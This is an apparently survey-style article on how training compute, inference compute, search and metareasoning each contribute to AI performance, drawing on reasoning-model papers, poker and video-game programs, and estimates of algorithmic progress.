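|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times | 10–100 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning | 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Many samples, expensive verification | 10 times | 28 times |
| Many samples, cheap verification | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

When answers are easy to check, sampling keeps helping for much longer, so inference can replace training compute over a wider range. But each tenfold reduction in training compute then requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute, compared with 28-fold when answers are hard to check. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this wider range only in programming and formal proofs.

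By their rule of thumb, a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need about 10^13 FLOP per answer. A million samples would take 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the training compute. That is reasonable for one important theorem, but ten million such requests would take as much compute as training the model.

The number of requests enters directly into a formula in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, and inference about 2 per parameter for each token the model processes. Suppose that a developer could either make a model M times larger or keep it small and spend the same total compute on longer or more numerous answers. The small model can then multiply its inference compute by

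M + 3 × (pretraining tokens / inference tokens) × (M − 1)

With M = 14, as in the paper's main comparison, the small model can use about 18 times as much compute per answer if the larger model would process ten times as many tokens in use as in pretraining, and about 404 times as much if it would process only a tenth as many. The small model generally did better when use was light compared with pretraining.

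*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters and a well-chosen search strategy outscored one with 405 billion on AIME and a set of 500 other mathematics problems, using 100 to 1,000 times less compute in total. Nearly all of this difference must come from pretraining, since the tests contained so few questions. Neither model was trained to reason at length.

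Ruiloba Portilla offers the most recent estimate. To score 70% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts differ only by a factor of 14. A factor of 14 is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex.

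A larger model also uses more compute per token, so token counts don't measure compute directly. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as a common scaling rule recommends, the better-trained models would be about 3.2 times as large, and the extra inference compute would be a factor of only about 4.5. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, so better methods may explain some of the difference attributed to training compute.

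The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference seems to replace training best on tasks already within the smaller model's reach.

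### Ord's comparison of the two slopes

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the slopes of o1's two charts. By his reading, a hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it about half as much, from about 33% to 66%. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, accuracy rose at a similar rate, from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

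Because the slope for reinforcement learning is half that for inference, the same improvement requires squaring the factor by which compute grows. An improvement that takes 3 times as much inference compute takes about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute, and one that takes 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord argued that this had been worthwhile only because reinforcement learning started from so little compute. If it grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by about 9%. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He concluded that these cheap gains were nearly exhausted and that further progress from compute would come mainly from inference, which developers have to pay for with every answer.

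He also estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would need a million times more reinforcement learning. He got this figure by assuming that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference, then squaring the 1,000. At the Hex rate, 100 times more training is worth only about 225 times more inference, which reduces the estimate to about 50,000. Either number is out of reach once reinforcement learning dominates the cost of training, but the twentyfold difference shows how unreliable such a chain of estimates is.

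The slopes come from one company's results on one exam, and from charts without numbers on the compute axis. They also depend on each other. Longer answers help o1 so much because reinforcement learning taught it to use them, so part of the gain Ord attributes to inference comes from training. He accepts that teaching models to use longer answers may be reinforcement learning's most important effect, but this overlap makes the two slopes a poor guide to how much each kind of compute contributed.

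Critics also replied that developers could find more efficient training methods. *DeepSearch* is a small example. A 5.7-fold saving would be about three-quarters of an order of magnitude, but a one-off saving shifts the curve without making it steeper. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, which is stronger evidence against the idea that progress now depends mainly on longer answers. This finding doesn't show whether the improvement comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or copying from larger models.

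The cost of inference is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 each year, or by a factor of 27 in another calculation that leaves out an outlier. At those rates, an answer that needs a hundred times more compute than users can afford today would become affordable in 13 to 17 months. Ord is right that extra inference raises the cost of every answer at any given moment, but falling prices make this a weaker reason to expect slow progress over several years.

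## How language models decide how long to think

Long answers cost money and take time even when prices are falling, so it matters which questions get them. Suppose a model has 4,000 tokens for two questions. On question A, it has a 95% chance of being right after 500 tokens, and more thinking doesn't help. On question B, it has a 20% chance after 2,000 tokens and an 80% chance after 3,500. An even split gives an expected 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15 right answers, because 1,500 of the tokens used on A don't help. Giving A 500 tokens and B 3,500 raises the expected number to 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75.

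The model has to estimate how much its chance of being right would change with more thinking, which is the value of computation applied to text. It can't rely on difficulty alone, because if its chance of answering B correctly stayed at 2% however long it worked, extra tokens would be wasted there too.

### Putting a price on tokens

A developer can train a model to think selectively by charging it for tokens:

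reward = (chance of being right with the extra tokens − chance without them) − price × number of extra tokens

At a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the penalty for 1,500 extra tokens is 0.15. On B, the extra tokens raise the chance of a right answer by 0.60, so the reward is 0.45, but on A they don't raise it, so the reward is −0.15. *Rational metareasoning for large language models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper as combining a reward based on the value of computation with expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on the best of its own answers.

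A price can also divide a fixed budget among many questions. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, let a program take 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sampled answers to each question and vote among them. For every question, it chooses the number of samples with the highest value of

accuracy − price × number of samples

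Suppose voting is right 50% of the time with one sample, 55% with four and 70% with 16. With a penalty of 0.01 per sample, accuracy minus the total penalty is 0.49, 0.51 and 0.54, so 16 samples are best. With a penalty of 0.02, the values are 0.48, 0.47 and 0.38, so one is best. Raising the penalty never increases the total number of samples used, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits the budget.

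These accuracies aren't available for a new question, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from clues that are easy to compute, such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty. The best allocation gave one sample each to the easiest questions and those the model was very unlikely to solve, and more to those in between. With a budget of three samples per question, DeepSeek-V3 solved 57.5% of a set of competition problems, compared with 53.4% when the program allotted samples at random. Giving more samples to longer questions did no better than random allotment.

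The paper also reports a 5.8-point lead over an equal split, but that split used only two samples per question, and voting between two answers is no better than taking one. Even the four-point gain may be too high, because the researchers estimated the accuracy of 16-sample voting from only three votes per question, so some questions probably seemed to benefit from more samples by luck. In a separate test with repeated random splits of the data, the classifier matched the best choice only 82% of the time, compared with 91–99% in the main results.

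### Choosing a mode in the first token

A model can also make the choice itself. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each answer with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. A right answer of L tokens earned these rewards:

- **NoThink:** 1.3 × 0.99984^L
- **Short:** 1.2 × 0.99994^L
- **Long:** 1, whatever the length

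A wrong answer received no reward. A correct answer of 256 tokens received 1.25 in NoThink, 1.18 in Short and 1 in the third mode. At 3,000 tokens, it received 0.80 in NoThink and 1 in the other two. During training, the researchers also marked an answer wrong if it ran past 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short. Without these limits, the model could write "Short" and then think at any length.

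The main difficulty is that a mode with a slight early advantage gets more practice, improves, and soon displaces the others. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore adjusted the training to favour modes the model was underusing. By the end of training, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of answers, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. It chose Long more often on problems people had rated as harder, although it was never given those ratings.

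| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 79.6% | 78.2% | 41% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 83.1% | 78.1% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.5% | 27.6% | 13% for both years |
| AIME 2025 | 23.1% | 22.2% | 13% for both years |

On MATH-500, the model saved a lot of computation with almost the same accuracy. On GSM8K, it saved even more but made about 30% more mistakes. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used the same mode. They estimated that matching the adaptive model's accuracy with fixed modes would take 27% more tokens on MATH-500 and considerably more on GSM8K.

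An earlier attempt to teach a model when to think longer failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The model soon used the same mode for every puzzle. Its correct answers were short on both easier and harder puzzles, and thinking longer did not help it solve the ones it failed, so it had no examples from which to learn when longer thinking was useful.

### Deciding while the answer is under way

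An estimate of a problem's difficulty is least informed at the first token, before the model has done any work on the problem. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates its estimate at every token. The model already computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, including some it never uses. The researchers trained it to use those spare scores to predict how good the finished answer will be and how many tokens remain, which requires no extra passes through the model.

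A program then uses the predictions to decide which of several partial answers to continue. It tries to maximise

expected score of the best answer − price × (α × total tokens + (1 − α) × tokens in the longest answer)

The total length of the answers measures computation, and the length of the longest one measures waiting time. The program needs to predict how likely each possible score is, not only the average score. If two answers are both certain to score 0.5, the second adds nothing. If each is equally likely to score 0 or 1, independently of the other, the better one scores 0.75 on average, so the second may be worth the extra computation and any extra waiting time.

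On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.8% with this method and 53.1% with majority voting, using nearly the same amount of compute. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, the scores were 92.2% and 91.0%. Majority voting is a weak comparison because it uses no learned judgement of which answers are good. When the model used its own trained evaluations to choose among complete answers, it scored 59.4% on AIME and 91.6% on the mixture. Compared with this stronger baseline, adaptive allocation added about six points on AIME and less than one on the mixture.

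"Cost" in this comparison is 90% waiting time and 10% computation. The adaptive method may have used more computation than voting, because it could start up to eight answers while voting used three. A simpler rule that dropped any answer with a low predicted score got 43.3% on AIME, well below voting, which suggests that careless pruning can lead to lower accuracy than no pruning.

All these methods depend on good estimates. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a separate network to score each reasoning step, and used those scores to direct the computation. Their gains were weakest on the hardest problems, which they attribute to less reliable scores there.

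### Agents that must save tokens for later

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by using software tools. Thinking longer at one step may prevent a mistake that takes many steps to repair, but it leaves fewer tokens for later decisions. In two of the five benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, the agent had 8,192 tokens for up to 20 steps and could choose a limit of either 128 or 1,024 tokens for each step. If it used all the tokens each limit allowed, it could choose the higher limit for at most six of 20 steps.

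To learn when long thinking is worthwhile, PORA restores the same situation twice during training and has the agent finish the task once with each allowance. A small network learns to predict the difference in final quality and in total processing. In use, the program adds a small bonus for processing saved to the predicted gain in quality, then subtracts a penalty that depends on how tight the remaining budget is. It chooses long thinking if the result is zero or higher.

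| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

Yan and colleagues report leads of 17 to 33 points over the best outside method on the memory tasks. Most of this lead comes from the rest of their agent, because the agent easily beats those methods even when it always thinks briefly. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of allocation itself, and it ranges from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 6.5. The largest gain is ten more questions out of 155, and the programming gain is one problem out of 126. The token savings are clearer, since PORA used about half as many tokens in programming as the agent that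 always thought long. The differences between the policies were smaller with other language models.

### Models that must divide one budget themselves

Reasoning models without such help are poor at rationing tokens. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with 50 exams of each length. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could skip questions or answer them in any order. The models were two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

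The first three rows below give rank correlations with the number of tokens spent on a question. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities always rise together, −1 means one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
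| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Score compared with an equal split | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used too many tokens on the early ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash made a serious attempt at an average of 4.5 questions in exams of 10, and only 4.7 in exams of 20. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this link weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models keep going once they have started a hard question, rather than deciding in advance to give it more tokens.

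To see whether the models picked the right questions, the researchers had them answer each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens and ranked the questions by points earned per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the models' choices overlapped 59% with the top-ranked questions, exactly the overlap expected by chance, and 76% with the earliest questions. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed even with the separate 40,960-token budget.

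Telling the five smaller models to plan ahead raised the share of questions they attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not make them favour valuable questions. When the easy questions were worth the most, putting the hard ones first lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 points. The smaller models' scores changed by less than three points, and Qwen3-32B tended to start with the later questions, so models do not always answer questions in the order given.

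The comparison with an equal split is not entirely fair, because in the equal split the models answered each question in a separate prompt, without the distraction of the others. The exams also gave no running count of tokens used, which may have made rationing harder. No models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were tested. The same pattern appeared in a test of reading computer code, where the correlation between the order of the questions and the order in which the models worked on them was 0.99.

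These results are compatible with the successes of Kassenaar and Manvi. Their models learned to judge one question at a time, while an exam also requires comparing each question with the others that share its token budget. Training that rewards each answer separately, as DeepSeek's did, does little to teach a model that comparison.

### Effort settings and routers

In deployed systems, people still help decide how long a model thinks. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, lets developers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, lets them limit the number of thinking tokens. A lower setting acts much like a higher price per token, and the person who chooses the setting judges how much a better answer is worth.

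When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router automatically sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length, depending on factors such as the request's complexity and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Like Kassenaar's first token, the router's choice comes before the work starts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, offers adaptive thinking, in which the model itself decides when and how much to think, with the effort setting as general guidance.

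### Savings and new abilities

This kind of metareasoning explains much more of the recent gains in efficiency than of the new abilities. In Kassenaar's experiment, the version of the model that always reasoned at length used 60% more tokens than the adaptive one and scored two points higher on MATH-500, at 80.2%. By comparison, reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold.

A developer can improve results by using the saved tokens to make answers longer. Cutting tokens by 41% frees enough to make every answer 1.7 times as long, which would add about seven points on AIME at the rate Ord read from o1's inference chart. But Kassenaar's model saved only 13% on AIME itself, enough to add about two points. These estimates are rough because they apply o1's curve to another model, but they suggest that better allocation adds little on exams where nearly every problem needs long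 reasoning.

Allocation can improve results directly when the budget is too small for long thinking everywhere, as in PORA's memory tasks, or when users won't wait, as in Manvi's comparison. The gains in these cases were usually a few points. A reasoning model also learns through reinforcement learning when to check a step, try another approach or stop. If those habits count as metareasoning, metareasoning could contribute much more, but none of these experiments separates their effect from that of everything else the model learned.

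## What computing power, learning and search each contributed

The table below compares the main systems and four game programs that lacked part of AlphaGo's design. Libratus and Pluribus play poker, OpenAI Five plays the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft II.

| System | Learned judgement | Search when answering | Metareasoning | Simulator or verifier | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
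| AlexNet | Deep network | None | None | None (human labels) | 2 GPUs, under a week |
| Go programs, 2006–2015 | Mostly simple patterns | MCTS | Bandit rule | Rules of Go | Little |
| AlphaGo | Deep networks | MCTS | Bandit rule, some control of time | Rules of Go | About 4 GPU-years, plus self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero | Deep network | MCTS | Bandit rule | Rules of Go | About 464,000 chip-hours |
| Libratus | Table of strategies | To the end of the hand | Skips poor actions in training | Rules of poker | About 15 million core-hours |
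| Pluribus | Table of strategies | Part of the hand | Skips poor actions in training | Rules of poker | 12,400 core-hours |
| OpenAI Five | Deep network | None | None | Game engine | About 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| AlphaStar | Deep network | None | None | Game engine | 384 TPU units, 44 days |
| QT-Opt (robot grasping) | Deep network | One movement ahead | None | Automatic check of each grasp | 800 robot-hours of practice |
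| Reasoning models | Deep network | Mostly within the written steps | Learned answer length, effort settings | Answer checkers, program tests | Probably over 10^26 FLOP for the largest |

Deep networks worked without look-ahead search in vision and video games, and search worked without deep networks in poker and the older Go programs. Metareasoning never appears alone, because it needs a search or a chain of thought to direct, and no system in the table calculates the value of a computation. Every program here that beat the best human players trained by playing a game that a computer could run with little computation and score automatically. Most of these programs also used a lot of computing power, but Pluribus clearly did not.

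### Poker programs without deep networks

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other hands. A player who bets only with the best cards reveals them by betting. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus handles this in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 10^161 decision points.

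Before a match, Libratus computes a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game, which rounds bets to a few sizes and treats similar hands as identical. It plays this game against itself and tracks each action's regret, or how much more it would have won by choosing that action instead. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. Under the usual rule, regrets of 30, 10 and −5 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and zero. The resulting blueprint is a large table of probabilities, with no neural network.

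Libratus usually starts searching in the third of the four betting rounds. It then solves the rest of the hand in much finer detail, considering each possible combination of cards separately and including its opponent's exact bet.

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus with and without this search against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. With only the blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 per hand, give or take 15. With the full search, it won by 63, give or take 28. Baby Tartanian8 itself had beaten the next two best programs by 12 and 24. In January 2017, the full version of Libratus beat four professionals by 147 per hand over 120,000 hands.

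Search therefore turned rough equality with the previous best program into a clear lead. But the result depended on the kind of search. In one small version of poker, the researchers calculated how much a perfect opponent could win against each strategy. Without search, the figure was 41. A search that assumed the opponent would keep following the blueprint raised it to 397, while the safer method used in Libratus lowered it to 10.

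*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays against five opponents and searches only part of the way through a hand. An ordinary search that stops early can fail badly when information is hidden. Suppose a program playing rock, paper, scissors assumes that its opponent will choose each option with equal probability. All three options then look equally good, so the program might always play rock, and a real opponent would soon learn to play paper. Pluribus avoids this by assuming that, where its search stops, every player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. A lopsided strategy then scores poorly in the search, because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it.

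Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against groups of five professionals, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and cost an estimated $144. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, the computation took 12,400 core-hours, compared with around 15 million for Libratus. During play, Pluribus used 28 processor cores and Libratus used 1,400.

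So a modest amount of training was enough for Pluribus, but Libratus had gained from search on top of training that took a great deal of computing power. The main results for Pluribus don't include a version without search, so they don't show how much search made up for a blueprint trained with little computing power. The two programs also differ in the number of players and the efficiency of their training methods.

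Pluribus and Libratus both saved computation by skipping some actions during training. Pluribus ignored actions with very negative regret in 95% of its training rounds, and a similar rule made Libratus's training three times as fast. Libratus also used the nights between sessions to work out responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. These rules are metareasoning in the same loose sense as UCT.

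### StarCraft II and Dota 2 without look-ahead

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players move units around a map they can only partly see, and act continuously instead of taking turns. OpenAI Five controlled all five members of a Dota 2 team. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a network with 159 million parameters gave a probability for each possible action, and the program picked one at random according to those probabilities. It made about 20,000 choices per game, each among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, and never simulated what would happen next.

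The program acted 7.5 times a second, which left 0.13 seconds per action, so searching would have been very hard. To play out 100 alternatives for ten seconds each in that time, the game engine would have had to run about 7,500 times faster than normal. In training, OpenAI ran the engine at about half the normal speed.

The training used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI estimates that the program played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Excluding those, it won 99.0%.

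These games were easier than ordinary Dota 2 in some ways. They included only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out several items. The program bought items according to hand-written rules, and it read the state of the game directly instead of interpreting the screen.

The 770 petaflop/s-days were more than the final design needed, because OpenAI kept changing the program and the game changed too. OpenAI then trained the final design from scratch with about 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new version beat the original in more than 98% of games. A first success can therefore take several times as much compute as getting the same result once researchers know how.

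AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players of StarCraft II, then improved by playing against a "league" of other networks, some of which specialised in finding its weaknesses. Imitation alone put it above about 84% of ranked players. After league training, it ranked above 99.8% of them and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. It was still not clearly better than the best professionals.

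The Register (2019) calculated that AlphaStar's training would have cost an outside customer about $3.2 million at Google's prices. That is more than 20,000 times the estimate for Pluribus, but the games differ too much to infer from this how much training search can replace.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show that deep learning can reach professional level in a long, complicated game without look-ahead. They are better evidence for this than the chess network that played without search, because that network learned from Stockfish's searches, while neither of these programs was trained using look-ahead. Nobody added a good search to either program and measured the difference, so search might still have helped.

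A high win rate could also hide weaknesses, as it did in KataGo. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five in the public games. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience, and suggested that this might be because the training methods did not guarantee an unbeatable strategy. But Pluribus has no such guarantee with six players either.

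### How fast training compute grew

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, it grew about 300,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which used estimates for more than 100 systems, found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI's chart had far fewer points and ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time.

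Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Over five years, that multiplies compute by about 1,200, while OpenAI's rate would multiply it by about 200,000. Chips improved much more slowly than either rate, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

### Reaching the same result with less compute

Developers also learned to use compute more efficiently. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress by how much less training compute newer methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

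That figure applies to one fairly low level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), fitted a model to many image classifiers with different levels of accuracy. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 650, but the ends of the interval give factors of about 10 and 2 million. They also concluded that better algorithms had been about as important as more compute, though the wide interval makes this a rough judgement.

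A more direct comparison comes from Go. In 2019 David Wu, the developer of KataGo, reported that it matched the strength of ELF OpenGo, a rebuild of AlphaZero, with about 50 times less compute, training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated that one change alone, searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves in its training games and quickly on the rest, reduced the training compute by a factor of 1.37. Like the gain of about 100 Elo points in Pachi, this was a useful improvement from using computation more selectively, but it was small compared with the total improvement.

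Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that faster hardware might account for about half of this, though she called the hardware estimates very noisy. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) instead calculated how well a modern program would play on old computers. It found that Stockfish would match Deep Blue's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov with 480 custom chips.

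Stockfish's developers choose changes by running enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers. They could not have run those tests on the hardware of 1994, so programmers at the time might not have been able to write Stockfish. Some of what looks like progress in software therefore depends on earlier progress in hardware.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, and steady gains in performance required exponential growth in compute. In chess and Go, this is partly because performance is measured in Elo ratings. Neumann and Gros point out that the Elo scale is logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. In Connect Four,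 for example, every tenfold increase in compute adds 220 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 3.5.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to several hundred published models and estimated that the compute language models need for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the individual inventions responsible.

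Researchers trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as better optimisers and better ways of representing word order. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. From other research, they estimated that inventions they didn't test, such as better text processing, contributed less than another factor of ten. This left at least a factor of 200 unexplained.

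Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain came from the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, while a Transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

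A simplified example shows how this can look like continuous invention. Suppose that matching a new design trained with C FLOP takes the old design

C × (C / 10^15)^0.25 FLOP

The new design saves no compute at 10^15 FLOP, a factor of 10 at 10^19 and a factor of 100 at 10^23, so a researcher with a small computer would see little reason to switch. If developers increase their compute by 4.1 times a year, the measured saving grows by about 42% a year (4.1^0.25 = 1.42), even if nobody invents anything after the first year.

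Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on the general trend for notable models, which is lower than the level for the top models. At that scale, the Transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, because developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total would be only about 20.

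The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline model. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later improvement becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as a Transformer without that improvement, so that comparison shows no progress over time.

The main weakness of this account is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay Ho wrote in a personal capacity, calls this extrapolation heroic, though he thinks the result makes dependence on scale more plausible. His own 2024 paper tested for this effect and found it negligible. But newer models are usually also larger, so it is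 hard to tell from a fit to past models whether efficiency rose with time or with scale. The experiments avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the gap grows with scale, even if its size in 2023 is very uncertain.

Data is another explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training methods from each period between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, the better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The text improved mainly because its collectors got better at extracting and filtering web pages.

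Patel and Han warn that this may not hold for the largest models, which can learn from more varied text and need a great deal of it. Their measure also does not count changes that make a large training run possible, such as those that keep the calculations from breaking down. Neither their experiment nor Gundlach's includes the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

Ho's best guess in his essay is that all progress in training methods and data, including reinforcement learning, multiplies efficiency by about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error. The evidence supports rapid progress but is too weak to show whether compute or efficiency has grown faster in recent years.

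### Why the shares don't add up

Even perfect measurements would not give a single correct answer to how much each ingredient contributed, because their effects can multiply. Suppose a developer gets 100 times as much compute and a method that makes each unit 10 times as effective. Together they are equivalent to 1,000 times the original compute. Removing the method would leave 100 times, a loss of 90%, while removing the extra compute would leave 10 times, a loss of 99%. These losses add up to 189%, so they can't be each ingredient's share of the total.

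Logarithms fix this example. The total is three orders of magnitude, of which compute supplied two and the method one, so their shares are 67% and 33%. But this works only if each ingredient multiplies the result by the same amount regardless of the others, and often it doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from their individual improvements and got a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9. The savings in Patel and Han's experiment multiply to 44, but their figure for the joint improvement, 1.57 times a year, comes to only about 15 over six years. Improvements often fix some of the same problems. In AlphaGo, too, how much the policy network contributed depended on which other parts were present.

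Ingredients can also need each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 10** | 100 | 1,000 |
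| **A = 100** | 100 | 10,000 |

From the top left, better algorithms alone add nothing, more compute alone multiplies capability by 10, and both together multiply it by 100. If the algorithms improve first, compute accounts for the whole gain, but if compute grows first, each accounts for half of it on a logarithmic scale.

One way to settle this is to average each factor's contribution over the possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. Compute gets the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%, and the algorithms get 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to compare compute and algorithms in image recognition. The shares always add up to 100%, but they are averages over possible histories, most of which never happened. We can't infer from them what would happen if compute stopped growing. In this example, if it stopped with A and T both at 100, better algorithms would add nothing.

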